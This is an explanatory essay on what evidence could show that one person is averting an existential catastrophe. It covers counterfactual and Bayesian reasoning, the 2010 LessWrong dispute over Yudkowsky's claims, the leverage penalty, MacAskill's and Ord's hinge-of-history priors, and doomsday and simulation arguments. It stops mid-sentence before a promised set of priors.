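# What evidence would show that one person is averting an existential catastrophe

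## What the claim says, and how the dispute about it began

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Standard examples of possible causes are large asteroid impacts, nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some people spend their careers trying to reduce one of these dangers, and a few have believed, or have seemed to others to believe, that humanity's survival depends on what they in particular do. This belief sounds like a delusion and often probably is one, but it can be true. An officer who has to decide whether a warning of nuclear attack is genuine may really be in that position for a few minutes.

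Both people who believe that one person is averting an existential catastrophe and people who mock that belief tend to confuse several claims that would take very different evidence to establish.

### Four claims of increasing strength

The most modest claim an engineer working on asteroid deflection can make is that her work somewhat lowers the risk from asteroids. To support this, she has to show that impacts are a real danger, that deflection can work, and that her calculations make a successful deflection a little more likely. She does not have to know whether an asteroid is coming, because her work can lower the risk even if none is, just as a helmet lowers a cyclist's risk of injury even on a ride without a fall.

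It is a much stronger claim that some act of hers is pivotal, meaning that without it the catastrophe happens and with it the catastrophe does not. Now a particular asteroid has to be on course for the Earth. It has to be large enough to end civilisation for good, and the mission has to succeed because of a correction that she made, in the sense that the uncorrected mission would have missed. General evidence that deflection research is useful settles none of this. (Some writers on AI use "pivotal act" for a decisive step by the developers of an AI system, which is a different idea.)

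Suppose she did make the correction, and the mission would have missed without it. A colleague who checked the figures the next morning might have found the same error. The uniqueness claim adds that nobody else would have done the same thing in time. The evidence for this claim is about who else could have done it, who would have wanted to, and how long they had. Replaceability is the probability that someone else would have produced the same effect if the person had not acted, and it can be high even when somebody had to act.

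Finally, she might claim to be among the most important people in history. Even if she performed a pivotal act that nobody else would have performed, she would need to know what other people did to support this claim. The astronomer who first saw the asteroid and the official who paid for the launch may have been just as indispensable, in which case she shares her rank with them. Someone in an earlier century may also have averted a disaster that would have left no engineers at all.

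The pivotal claim and the uniqueness claim are less likely to be true together than either is alone, because both must hold. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance that her correction was pivotal and, if it was, a one in ten chance that nobody else would have caught the error. She should then put the chance of both at one in a hundred. Good evidence that her field does useful work will barely raise either of the one-in-ten estimates.

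### The four possible cases

For any act, we can ask whether the catastrophe happens if the person acts and whether it happens if they do not. The two yes-or-no answers give four possible cases.

| | Catastrophe if the person does not act | Survival if the person does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe if the person acts** | Catastrophe either way | Doomed by the act |
| **Survival if the person acts** | Saved by the act | Survival either way |

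The counterfactual is what would have happened had the person not acted, including whatever other people would have done instead. A correction that a colleague would have made the next morning therefore belongs under "survival either way", however badly the mission needed it.

The possibilities include more than the success and failure in the left-hand column. The right-hand column holds cases that are easy to overlook, in which the danger was never going to materialise, others would have dealt with it, or the act itself caused the disaster. For instance, a deflection attempt could push a harmless asteroid onto a collision course.

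A little arithmetic shows why "doomed by the act" matters. Let *C* be the probability of catastrophe either way, *S* the probability of being saved by the act, and *D* the probability of being doomed by it. Without the act the total risk is *C* + *S*. With the act it is *C* + *D*. Net risk reduction is the total existential risk without the act minus the total with it:

(*C* + *S*) − (*C* + *D*) = *S* − *D*

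*C* cancels out, so a person can be quite unsure how likely a catastrophe is with or without the act and still estimate the act's effect. If *C* is 10%, *S* is 3% and *D* is 2%, and the remaining 85% is the chance that humanity survives either way, the act reduces the total risk from 13% to 12%. Someone who looked only at the 3% would overstate the benefit threefold. Gross risk reduction is the fall in risk from the danger the person is working on, ignoring any danger the work creates. People usually have this figure in mind when they describe their own efforts.

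### Claims made before the event and after it

Before the event, all four cases are still possible, and the claim is a forecast. The engineer has to argue that the asteroid is coming, that her correction will work, and that nobody else would make it.

If people are still alive after the event, they can rule out "catastrophe either way" and "doomed by the act". They then have to decide between "saved by the act" and "survival either way", which look alike from the outside because in both cases the person acted and nothing terrible happened. Investigators can examine the asteroid's track and the mission's logs, which is a large advantage over forecasting, but they still have to work out what would have happened if the person had not acted.

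An everyday case shows the reasoning. A woman calls her brother at 6:15 on the morning of his flight. He had set his alarm for 6:00. He catches the plane, and she later tells him that he would have missed it without her call.

If he sleeps through the alarm one morning in ten, the prior probability that he was still asleep, before considering what happened on this particular morning, is 10%. But he also answered in a thick, sleepy voice. If he would sound like this nine times in ten when the call had just woken him, and three times in ten when he had already been up for a quarter of an hour, then the sleepy voice is three times as probable if he overslept as if he did not. This factor of three is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by three gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. The voice is evidence for the sister's claim, but she is still more likely to be wrong than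 right.

The fact that he caught the plane does not support her claim, though she will probably mention it first. He would have caught it whether the call woke him or he had been up since six, so the likelihood ratio is one and the odds do not change. By the same reasoning, the bare fact that humanity survived does not favour "saved by the act" over "survival either way".

Suppose that on half of the mornings when the brother overslept and his sister didn't call, his flatmate would have knocked on the door in time. Replaceability is then one half, and the probability that the flight depended on the sister falls from 25% to 12.5%.

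### The 2010 dispute on LessWrong

The best-known argument about a living person's claim of this kind took place in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rationality. It concerned Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of both the forum and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SIAI regarded general AI as the most serious existential risk. Yudkowsky worked on what he called Friendly AI, roughly AI that acts on human preferences.

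Yudkowsky's critic, who wrote as multifoliaterose, was a graduate student in pure mathematics who wished that more people took existential risk seriously. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), he objected to Yudkowsky's answer about what would happen if a meteorite hit Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had said that Michael Vassar of SIAI would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Marcello Herreshoff would have the task of spotting a successor with Yudkowsky's abilities if one appeared, but Yudkowsky did not know of anyone at the time who could fill the role.

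Taken literally, the remark is a counterfactual that includes a claim of uniqueness. The claim is hedged, since not knowing of a replacement is weaker than saying that none exists, and it does not compare Yudkowsky with anyone in the past. Multifoliaterose thought people would easily read it as the larger claim that Yudkowsky's work had higher expected value to humanity than the work of virtually everyone alive. A commenter called JRMayne took Yudkowsky to be saying that he was the most important person in human history. Yudkowsky replied without disputing this, and multifoliaterose treated his silence on the point as confirmation. The argument about who could replace a researcher became one about historical rank, and as a result the participants talked past one another for much of the following thread.

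In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, multifoliaterose's first complaint was that Yudkowsky's claims about himself had increased existential risk, and would have done so even if they were true. People who don't believe what a speaker says about himself, he argued, become less willing to think about the danger the speaker warns of. He added that the public lacked the information to check such claims. This last point is more useful for judging the claims, because a claim can be true, and its maker can have good grounds for it, while everybody else has no good reason to accept it.

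Airedale, an SIAI donor and former visiting fellow, offered a milder reading of the meteorite remark in the comments on *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), a later post in the same series. Yudkowsky had acknowledged elsewhere that other people had equal or greater ability. On Airedale's account, few people combined that ability with the wish to make Friendly AI their life's work. If so, the uniqueness claim rested on other people's motivation as much as on their ability. Multifoliaterose found the acknowledgement reassuring and said it significantly lowered his confidence that Yudkowsky held the grander belief, though he still wanted an explicit denial.

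#### The visible-deed rule

Multifoliaterose's *Other Existential Risks* (2010) had meanwhile addressed the institute's case for concentrating on AI. Two days later, on 19 August, he published *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, which contains the rule that made the dispute memorable. He wrote that the modern world is so complicated that nobody, however talented, can have good reason to believe themselves the most important person in history before doing something that "very visibly and decisively alters the fate of humanity". He said that anyone who held the belief at present was suffering from "extreme delusions of grandeur". He added that he had experienced this himself in high school, when he believed that God had planned for him to save the human race.

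Multifoliaterose's rule in effect bars people from claiming the highest historical rank before the event. It is a good rough guide, since people can easily forecast their own decisive importance but rarely achieve it. The word "visibly" is a problem, however, because some achievements leave almost nothing for anyone to see. This may be true of an officer who correctly dismisses a false warning of attack. His claim might be just as good as that of an engineer who deflects an asteroid in full view of the world's telescopes, but only the engineer would be sure to pass.

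The rule was also narrower than its reputation. In the comments multifoliaterose allowed that people working on Friendly AI could credibly believe that their work had higher expected value than that of a very large majority of the population, perhaps 99.99%. He denied only that Yudkowsky could credibly think himself the person of highest expected value who had ever lived. (He also put the chance of Yudkowsky's playing a critical role in his own Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion, which other commenters promptly called overconfident.)

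#### The "forbidden conclusion" reply

Yudkowsky took the rule to cover the lesser claims too. He wrote that it seemed to imply that no one is ever allowed to believe they are saving the world, and he asked multifoliaterose whether he accepted that implication and, if not, why not.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in the thread under *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, where he argued that the rule leads to an absurd conclusion. His example was reflective decision theory, which would describe how an agent should reason about modifying itself. He thought this theory was key to Friendly AI and that practically nobody was working on it. If he was right and could know it, he would have grounds for thinking his own work enormously important. But according to the rule nobody can have such grounds, so nobody can know that the theory is critical, and he must have been mistaken to start work on it. This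 reasoning draws a conclusion about which problems matter in AI from a premise about personal psychology, specifically a resemblance to what multifoliaterose had believed in high school. Yudkowsky held that no such argument could be evidence about AI, and that the only way to find out whether the theory matters is to think about Friendly AI.

Elsewhere in the thread he described the general error as treating certain conclusions as forbidden on psychological grounds, when no observation ruled them out, and then working backwards to empirical premises that should be evaluated on their own. His own policy was to think about the problem directly and not worry about how important or unimportant that made him. He wrote that people should "blame the world, not me" if hardly anyone else was working on it.

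As advice about method this seems right. Whether an asteroid is coming and whether anyone is working on deflection are questions of fact, and an embarrassing answer is not evidence about either. But the reductio has a gap. If a problem is critical and almost nobody is working on it now, then working on it now is valuable. It does not follow that the person doing the work is the most important in history, which is the only belief the rule excluded. A commenter noted that if Yudkowsky died in a car accident tomorrow, other people might well take up these questions later. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at SIAI, had pointed out that they would probably do so as the need became more urgent. One can therefore know that reflective decision theory is critical without holding the forbidden belief. Yudkowsky would have needed the further, strong premise that he alone was doing this work and that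 nobody else would take it up later.

The instruction to judge each premise by itself has a second difficulty. If several premises together entail a conclusion, the probability that they are all true cannot exceed the probability of the conclusion. So independent grounds for thinking the conclusion extremely improbable, such as the record of people who had believed the same thing about themselves, would justify more doubt about the premises taken together. Multifoliaterose moved towards this position when he agreed with a commenter called khafra that his rule described a class of people and was not an absolute law. The disagreement is then about how improbable the conclusion is to begin with and how strong the evidence for the premises is.

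#### Separating the person from the world

Another commenter, who claimed the same role as Yudkowsky "just to a smaller extent", tried to take the argument apart. Under *The Importance of Self-Doubt* this commenter listed the steps that lead from the state of the world to a belief in one's own importance:

1. The world is in danger, and saving it would matter more than most other things that people can do.
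2. Creating Friendly AI is possible.
3. Friendly AI, if possible, would help to save the world.
4. A given person's work contributes to Friendly AI.
5. That person's work therefore contributes to saving the world.
6. Most people's work does not.
7. That person's activity is therefore more important than most people's.

Only the fourth step, the claim to be contributing, is about the person, so a flawed self-assessment can undermine only that step. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was overconfident about his technical contribution, but that this hardly mattered, because even a small contribution would be enough for the conclusion if the other steps held.

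The list is useful for showing where to aim a criticism, but it concludes only that the person's activity is more important than *most* people's, which multifoliaterose granted in his answer to it. JRMayne replied that the person under discussion also believed that nobody else could do the work and that only this project was likely to save the world. Neither belief appears on the list, and neither follows from making a small contribution. Someone else objected to the sixth step, arguing that everyone who keeps the technological world running, from farmers to chip designers, helps make any rescue possible. The answer in the thread was a counterfactual test, in which removing one farmer hardly changes the chance that the world survives. It is the right test, and it applies to researchers as well. A researcher makes less difference if a colleague would have done the same work a year later, just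 as one farmer makes less difference because there are other farmers.

Yudkowsky did not in the end assert that he would succeed. He wrote that success was not assured, and he disclaimed being the protagonist, on the ground that the world is not a story and has no plot. (He phrased the disclaimer as a double negative, and the commenters then argued about whether he had denied it or admitted it.)

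#### What multifoliaterose took back

On 1 October 2010, multifoliaterose published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, a list of the mistakes he thought he had made. He said he had been wrong to make such personal criticisms before thoroughly exploring other ways to achieve his aims, and that he could have spoken in more general terms. After long discussions with Shulman, he had also realized that he had misunderstood some of SIAI's activities and policies.

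In February 2014 he added notes to the original posts. In the note on *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, he acknowledged unnecessary negative connotations and wrote that the criticisms did not apply to MIRI as of 2014, because the organisation had changed substantially since 2010. In the note on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, he added that his picture of SIAI had been somewhat unrepresentative. He still thought his concerns were legitimate, but less significant than they had seemed at the time. He regretted the tone and personal focus of his criticism. He did not discuss the visible-deed rule itself in either the 2010 reflections or the 2014 notes.

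## How improbable the claim is before any evidence

The prior probability that a particular person is averting an existential catastrophe, before anyone examines their record, is the product of two probabilities. The first is the probability that we live at a decisive time, a period in which human choices settle whether humanity has a long future. The second is the probability that this person is decisive, given that the time is. If the asteroid engineer gives this century a 1% chance of being decisive, and thinks that one person in a million performs a pivotal act in a decisive century, her prior is one in a hundred million.

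Keeping the parts separate helps because some evidence bears on only one of them. News that a large asteroid is approaching would make it much more likely that the time is decisive, but the engineer could not learn from it whether she or one of eight billion other people is going to matter.

### The leverage penalty

The most severe proposal for a prior came out of a puzzle Yudkowsky posed in 2007, in which a mugger claims to have powers from outside our universe and offers to save an astronomical number of lives for five dollars. A common way to set priors is to give less probability to more complicated hypotheses, halving it for each extra binary digit (bit) needed to describe them. But a very short description can pick out a very large number, so the promised lives can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Someone who multiplies the lives by the probability will then hand over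 the money.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested solving this problem by reducing the prior in proportion to the number of people whose fate the claimant is said to decide. Yudkowsky named this the leverage penalty and developed it in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). If the lives of *X* people all depend on one person's decision, at most one of them can be that person, so someone picked at random has at most a 1 in *X* chance of it. Yudkowsky's version is a little looser. He allows up to ten people to share responsibility for an outcome, and up to ten decisions of similar weight to settle any one person's fate. A randomly chosen agent then has at most a 100 in *X* chance of being responsible for the fates of *X* people. When *X* is enormous, the factor of 100 hardly matters, and the prior is on the order of 1 in *X*.

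Yudkowsky applied this to the universe as it appears to us, with no aliens in sight and many galaxies within reach of our descendants. He put the potential future at 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, that is, a 1 followed by eighty zeros. (He borrowed the figure from the number of atoms in those galaxies and didn't defend it in detail.) About 10¹¹ humans, or a hundred billion, have lived on Earth, for no more than a century or so each. If they are jointly responsible for everything that follows, their share of all the life-centuries is

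10¹¹ ÷ 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁹

Allowing ten decisions for each fate raises this to about 10⁻⁶⁸.

Yudkowsky thought evidence could overcome a prior as low as 10⁻⁶⁸. One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of two, so twenty bits make a ratio of about a million. Raising that prior to even odds takes 68 × log₂10, or about 226 bits. Anyone who flips a coin 226 times and writes down the results can be justifiably confident of the sequence, even though it was just as improbable beforehand.

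### What ordinary experience can establish

Human eyes send the brain about a million bits per second. Yudkowsky argued that if only 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ life-centuries belong to humans on the original Earth, then looking around a room gives someone experiences that almost nobody else in the history of the universe will have. This evidence of being an Earthling easily outweighs the prior against it. On his reading, the leverage penalty lets people believe they are important, as long as they also believe their experiences are at least as rare as their influence is large.

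Yudkowsky then narrowed the group from all of humanity to a few individuals. He supposed that 10⁴ people in all of history make a major contribution to a project that ends up saving the galaxies. Being one of those ten thousand, out of 10¹¹ humans, is less probable by another factor of 10⁷, or about 23 bits. This brings the total to 249 bits, more than nine-tenths of which come from being an Earthling at all. He concluded that most clever arguments against believing oneself to be among the ten thousand are also arguments against believing oneself to be on Earth.

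He thought the extra 23 bits were easy to find as well. Few people have the experience of visiting an existential-risk charity's donation page and clicking the payment button, so that experience can identify someone as one of ten thousand donors.

This last step is too quick. Clicking the button shows only that a person gave money, not that the project will save anybody or that the gift was a major part of it, and a person must meet both conditions to be among the ten thousand. Donors to a useless project have the same experience. If there are a thousand of them for every donor to a project that works, the odds after the click are still a thousand to one against a given donor's project working.

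The argument about the 226 bits has a similar gap. People can see that they are on Earth by looking around the room, but the room would look the same if humanity were going to die out next year and nobody had any influence over 10⁸⁰ life-centuries. People can learn from this where they are within a universe that has a vast future. Whether our universe has one is a separate question that depends on how people should reason about their place among everyone who ever lives.

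### Truths that nobody could come to believe

Yudkowsky also made the main objection to the leverage penalty, which is that for numbers much larger than 10⁸⁰, no one could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to overcome it. In his story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The listener applies the penalty strictly and gives this a probability of about one in a googolplex. When the mugger tears open the sky, the listener still doesn't believe him. Under the rule he is right not to, because it would always be likelier that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to fake the experience. Yudkowsky calls him a Muggle, the Harry Potter word for a person without magic, because he cannot recognise what is in front of him.

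A few days later, a colleague of the listener discovers simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. If the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. But a war on Earth now could prevent those people from existing, so everyone alive today would have some influence over a googolplex lives. The listener calculates that such influence is too improbable to believe and tells his colleague that her equations must be wrong.

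The listener decides a question about physics by how important the answer would make him, which is the same kind of mistake Yudkowsky had accused multifoliaterose of making in 2010.

Yudkowsky proposed that someone who gave a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then meets strong evidence for it should suspect that the prior was wrong, rather than simply multiply the prior by the strength of the evidence and go on disbelieving. He admitted that this is not strictly coherent, but he thought it reasonable for beings with limited computing power. He knew of no better prior than a leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty, and he described the whole problem as still wide open.

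The objection matters little at the scale of existential risk because, as Yudkowsky stressed, evidence can overcome a penalty of 10⁻⁶⁸. He also advised against applying lessons from the mugger to real charities. But even here, the penalty awkwardly makes the prior for an act depend on what happens long afterwards. Suppose an officer correctly dismisses a false warning of nuclear attack and so prevents human extinction. If humanity would have ended soon afterwards anyway, he has decided the fate of about eight billion people, and the prior is around 10⁻¹⁰. If our descendants go on to fill the galaxies, the prior for the same act is dozens of orders of magnitude lower. The officer's decision can hardly depend on what happens in other galaxies a billion years later, so the extra improbability must belong to something else.

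### MacAskill's case against a decisive present

The philosopher Derek Parfit held that we live "during the hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if people act wisely in the next few centuries. William MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) argued that we are quite unlikely to live at such a time. The paper grew out of his 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and restated its argument in terms of people instead of centuries.

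MacAskill measures influence by how much expected good a person could do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it for later. By this measure, someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of politics, was influential whether or not they tried. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the entire human future was not influential if they had no way of knowing it. Pivotal acts are different because a person can perform one with no idea of its importance.

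MacAskill tested the hypothesis that we are among the most influential people ever, say the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He set a prior using the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever exists. By the same reasoning, before any evidence, a person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the hundred funniest people there.

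The Earth should remain habitable for roughly a billion years, or ten million centuries. A billion people per century would make 10¹⁶ people. If humans also settled a thousandth of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way at the same density, there would be about 10²⁴. The probability of being in the top million is then

10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

MacAskill compares this to dealing a royal flush three times in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the probability is one in a hundred million.

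As he recognised, a low prior is not enough to discredit a belief. The chance of dealing a shuffled pack of cards in any particular order is about 10⁻⁶⁸, close to Yudkowsky's figure for Earthlings, yet people believe the order they see. They would have reason to doubt that the pack was shuffled if the cards came out in perfect sequence, suit by suit. A shuffle is as likely to produce that order as any other, but the order could also be explained by nobody having shuffled the pack.

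MacAskill thinks that the belief in a decisive present is like the perfect sequence. The rival explanation is that the believer has reasoned badly:

P(bad reasoning) × P(now seems decisive, given bad reasoning) ≫ P(good reasoning) × P(now seems decisive, given good reasoning)

He gave two reasons to expect bad reasoning on this subject: present events are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to conclude that the risk is high. His historical example was Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to unify China, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

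The evidence would have to be very strong to overcome such a low starting probability. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten million. A randomised trial that barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a ratio of around three, and some statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. The arguments that the present is a decisive time in history are informal, and few outsiders have tested them.

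In the 2019 post, MacAskill also tried to estimate the ratio directly. He supposed that people in one of the past hundred centuries would have had strong-seeming evidence that they were living at the hinge of history. He considered this conservative, given the rise of the great religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and two world wars. The ratio is then at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Overall, he put the probability for the current century between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt very made-up.

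The argument from bad reasoning is most convincing against people who believe they are important because of a long chain of speculation about the future. It is less convincing against a duty officer with a missile warning on his screen, because he doesn't need such speculation to know that he is the officer on duty. He may still misjudge the warning or overestimate how much difference his decision makes.

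### A prior that falls with time

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has put existential risk this century at about one in six, thought the conclusion of *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* depended mostly on its choice of prior. He argued in the comments that it was wrong to spread the probability evenly over the whole future, because some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct in one century, it can't go extinct in a later one, so early centuries should get a larger share.

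Ord's illustration uses Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period and has not happened in *n* periods so far. If every value of that chance was equally likely at the start, the probability that the event happens in the next period is 1/(*n* + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a probability of roughly 1 in 2,000 for this century. Ord preferred a slightly different starting assumption that halves this figure.

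He also preferred to count lives rather than years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so by that measure the coming century is a much larger share of history than one part in 2,000. He arrived at a prior of 5% for a decisive event this century, or 2.5% on the more cautious assumption. He thought the available evidence could easily raise this above 10%.

MacAskill answered that the method goes wrong for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. The probabilities also do not add up to one. If there will be exactly three people, their chances of being the most influential total three-quarters, although one of them must be. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for superlatives like this when the total population was fixed. If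 nobody knew how many people would follow, he would use it even for strength, because the first person is then much more likely to be the strongest than the thousandth, who will probably never exist. He would also use it for events such as extinction, where an early occurrence rules out a later one. He objected that MacAskill's even spread of probability left almost no chance of extinction in the next century, whatever the evidence about nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

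Ord conceded that the simplest version of his rule gives a probability of only 1 in 2,001 that 2,000 centuries would pass without a decisive event. Either we have been very lucky or the chance per century is lower than the rule assumes.

It seems right that the prior for a catastrophe that can happen only once should fall over time, and Ord's critics in the thread mostly accepted this, but it is less clear how fast it should fall. One commenter combined several simple patterns, some rising over time, some falling and some flat. After accounting for causes coming before effects, the commenter arrived at a 2% chance that the most influential moment falls in the next ten centuries. Spread evenly, this is 0.2% per century, which is one twenty-fifth of Ord's higher figure and well above MacAskill's starting point.

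### Mogensen's objections

MacAskill's version of the hypothesis assumes a vast future population. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, pointed out that Parfit had in mind a time when humanity's survival is in doubt. If we knew that we were the most influential people in a civilisation that goes on to fill the galaxy, we would also know that humanity survives this century, and preventing extinction would no longer be urgent.

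Mogensen therefore considered a version in which the future population is astronomical only in expectation. The random-sampling argument gives a very different answer in this case. Let *N* be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. For any *N*, the chance of being in the top million is 1/*N*. When *N* is uncertain, the prior is the average of 1/*N* over the possible futures, not 1 divided by the average *N*.

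The average of 1/*N*, which is the correct prior, can be far higher than 1 divided by the average *N*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, and that otherwise 10²⁴ people are to come. Dividing 1 by the average *N* gives about 10⁻¹⁸. The 10% chance alone contributes 0.1 ÷ 7,700, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, to the average of 1/*N*, so the correct prior is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher.

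The mathematics is sound, but almost all of the higher figure comes from the future in which humanity dies out. Someone who claims only to be in a position to avert a catastrophe can include that future, because people who fail were also in that position. If they claim to have averted the catastrophe and that a vast future will follow, they have excluded extinction, so only the large values of *N* remain and the prior falls back to MacAskill's.

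Mogensen also found the word "influential" ambiguous, which matters for a second argument of MacAskill's. MacAskill argued that influence has risen for centuries along with knowledge and should keep rising, so the most influential people are probably still to come. For example, an educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and could have done nothing about an asteroid. But MacAskill defined expected good by our probabilities, not those of the people concerned. Given what we know, someone in 1600 might have had excellent opportunities without knowing it.

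The distinction between direct spending and investment is also unclear. MacAskill classed time spent increasing the number of altruists as investment, but allowed that past people might have been influential by shaping the values of an era. Even if direct spending does more good in each century than in the last, the returns to investment may have grown just as fast, so the trend may give no reason to wait.

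That dispute is about when to spend money, and it doesn't apply well to pivotal acts. An officer with minutes to judge a warning cannot postpone his decision to a later century when people are wiser.

### The surprise of being early

Yudkowsky's observation that most of the improbability comes from being an Earthling also applies to MacAskill's calculation. If 10²⁴ people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 10¹¹ is 10⁻¹³. Living early therefore accounts for thirteen of the eighteen orders of magnitude in MacAskill's prior. If the million most influential people are all among the first 10¹¹, someone who already knows that they live early needs to overcome only the remaining factor of 10⁵.

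There is even less to explain when the claim is about a single generation. On Mogensen's figures, the people now alive are about one in thirteen of everyone who has lived so far, so if some early generation is decisive, it is not very surprising that it is this one. Being early at all is the surprising part, and everyone alive today seems to be early, including people who think nothing important is going on.

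MacAskill himself gave strong reasons to think that early people are more influential. Everyone now lives on one planet, which a single disaster could ruin, and any two people on it can communicate almost instantly. The population is tiny compared with that of an interstellar civilisation. The world economy is also growing at a rate that cannot last. Growth of only 2% a year for ten thousand years would produce 10¹⁹ times the world's present output for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill accepted that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but doubted whether they live now rather than a few centuries from now. This is a much smaller doubt than a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ suggests. If the decisive century were equally likely to be any of the next thirty, each would have about a 3% chance.

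But if being early is so improbable, perhaps we should question whether we are early. A commenter on the 2019 post listed the possible explanations for why we seem to be at the start of a vast future that we can steer. We may be lucky. We may not be early, because the future is short or our world is a simulation. Or early people may have no special influence.

#### Random sampling and a short future

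The possibility of a short future leads to the doomsday argument. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, explained it with two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live, 100 billion and 100 trillion. A random human would be a thousand times more likely to be born about sixty-billionth if the total were 100 billion. Someone born in that position who began 95% confident in the larger total should drop to about 2%, based only on reasoning as if they were a random human.

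Yudkowsky's figures make this shift very large. If nobody comes after the first 10¹¹ humans, a randomly chosen person is certain to be one of them. If 10⁸⁰ life-centuries follow, the chance is 10⁻⁶⁹. So finding oneself among the first 10¹¹ humans, which was supposed to show enormous influence, would instead be evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10⁶⁹, that there is no enormous future to influence.

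Many philosophers avoid this conclusion by adding the self-indication assumption, which gives a hypothesis more prior probability in proportion to the number of observers it implies. The hypothesis of a larger human race then starts with a thousandfold advantage, and the evidence of an early birth exactly cancels it. People can again judge the future by physics and by what they know of particular dangers. MacAskill accepts both this assumption and self-sampling.

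The self-indication assumption has an implication that seems wrong to most people. Bostrom imagined two theories of physics that fit the data equally well, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts the assumption would tell the physicists to cancel the experiment that could decide between them, because the assumption already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more probable.

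Mogensen argued that, even with the self-indication assumption, discovering one's own importance raises a similar problem. Suppose that ten billion people live through the dangerous period and are more important than anyone else will ever be. They are 10% of a human race of 100 billion but 0.01% of one of 100 trillion, so discovering that one is among them again favours the short future by a thousand to one. He held that the self-indication assumption cannot cancel this too, because the bare knowledge "I am here now" has already offset the assumption's shift towards the long future. That knowledge implies that a person was born early enough to exist on either hypothesis, but not that they are important.

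The argument depends on a subtle point about how people identify their own location. Mogensen allowed that a fuller description, such as "on Earth during the dangerous period", might already contain the information about importance. He tentatively favoured a response that does not require settling this point. People can stay confident in a long future if they become less confident that they can affect it. Perhaps large institutions work in ways that prevent anything we do as individuals from changing existential risk. This response allows that a period could be decisive for the long future even if no ordinary person living then could affect the outcome.

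### If our world is a simulation

Simulations would also lower the chance that a given person has this much influence. A future civilisation with enough computing power might simulate its ancestors in such detail that the simulated people had experiences like ours. Suppose it creates *n* simulated copies of a person's experiences. If the person cannot tell whether they are real or simulated, their chance of being real is 1/(*n* + 1). Only the real person can prevent a catastrophe on the original Earth and so decide what happens to the galaxies.

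Yudkowsky considered the case in which *n* is 10²⁰. Someone who seemed to control the fate of 10⁸⁰ life-centuries would then control 10⁶⁰ on average, which is still so many that he said influence may remain large after the dilution. But the probability of actually having averted a real catastrophe falls to one part in 10²⁰ of what it was. *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* (Tomasik 2016) concludes that if most copies of us live in short-lived simulations, helping others in the near term does good many times over, while efforts to shape the far future mostly have no effect.

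All this assumes that the simulations exist. Bostrom's argument concludes only that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of those that could run them choose to, or we are almost certainly in one. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* makes clear that the argument also relies on premises about future technology that are far from obvious. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has put the chance that we live in a simulation at around 20%. That would lower a person's prior for being decisive in the real world by only a fifth, for instance from 1% to 0.8%.

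People who seem to live at the hinge of history may have reason to assign the simulation hypothesis a higher probability. In the 2019 post, MacAskill suggested that future historians would simulate turning points far more often than quiet periods, much as historians today study the industrial revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. But he was reluctant to move far towards the hypothesis when there was a more mundane explanation, that the arguments for a decisive present are not very good. The hypothesis also does little to distinguish between claimants, because it lowers the probability of the officer's, the engineer's and the crank's claims alike.

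### The priors that remain

Yudkowsky's 10⁻⁶⁸ and MacAskill's 10⁻¹⁸ are priors for someone who doesn't yet know that they live on a single planet, early in history. Everyone who makes or judges such a claim seems to know this. Applying either figure to a living person counts the improbability of being early against that person, when it applies equally to their critics. Those who accept the self-sampling assumption without the self-indication assumption still have a reason to assign a very low prior, but only to claims that include a vast future.

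The remaining estimates of the probability that this century is decisive range from about 0.1%, the lower end of MacAskill's own conclusion, to Ord's 5%. Neither end is firm. MacAskill's figure already takes some evidence into account, and Ord called the choice of a prior "a bit of an art". The range may also be somewhat low for a pivotal act, since one person could avert a catastrophe in a century that is not the most influential in history.

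For the person's share, the simplest method is to count. About eight billion people are alive. In a decisive century there might be a single decisive person, or as many as the ten thousand major contributors whom Yudkowsky imagined. Multiplying the two parts gives these priors for someone about whom nothing else is known:

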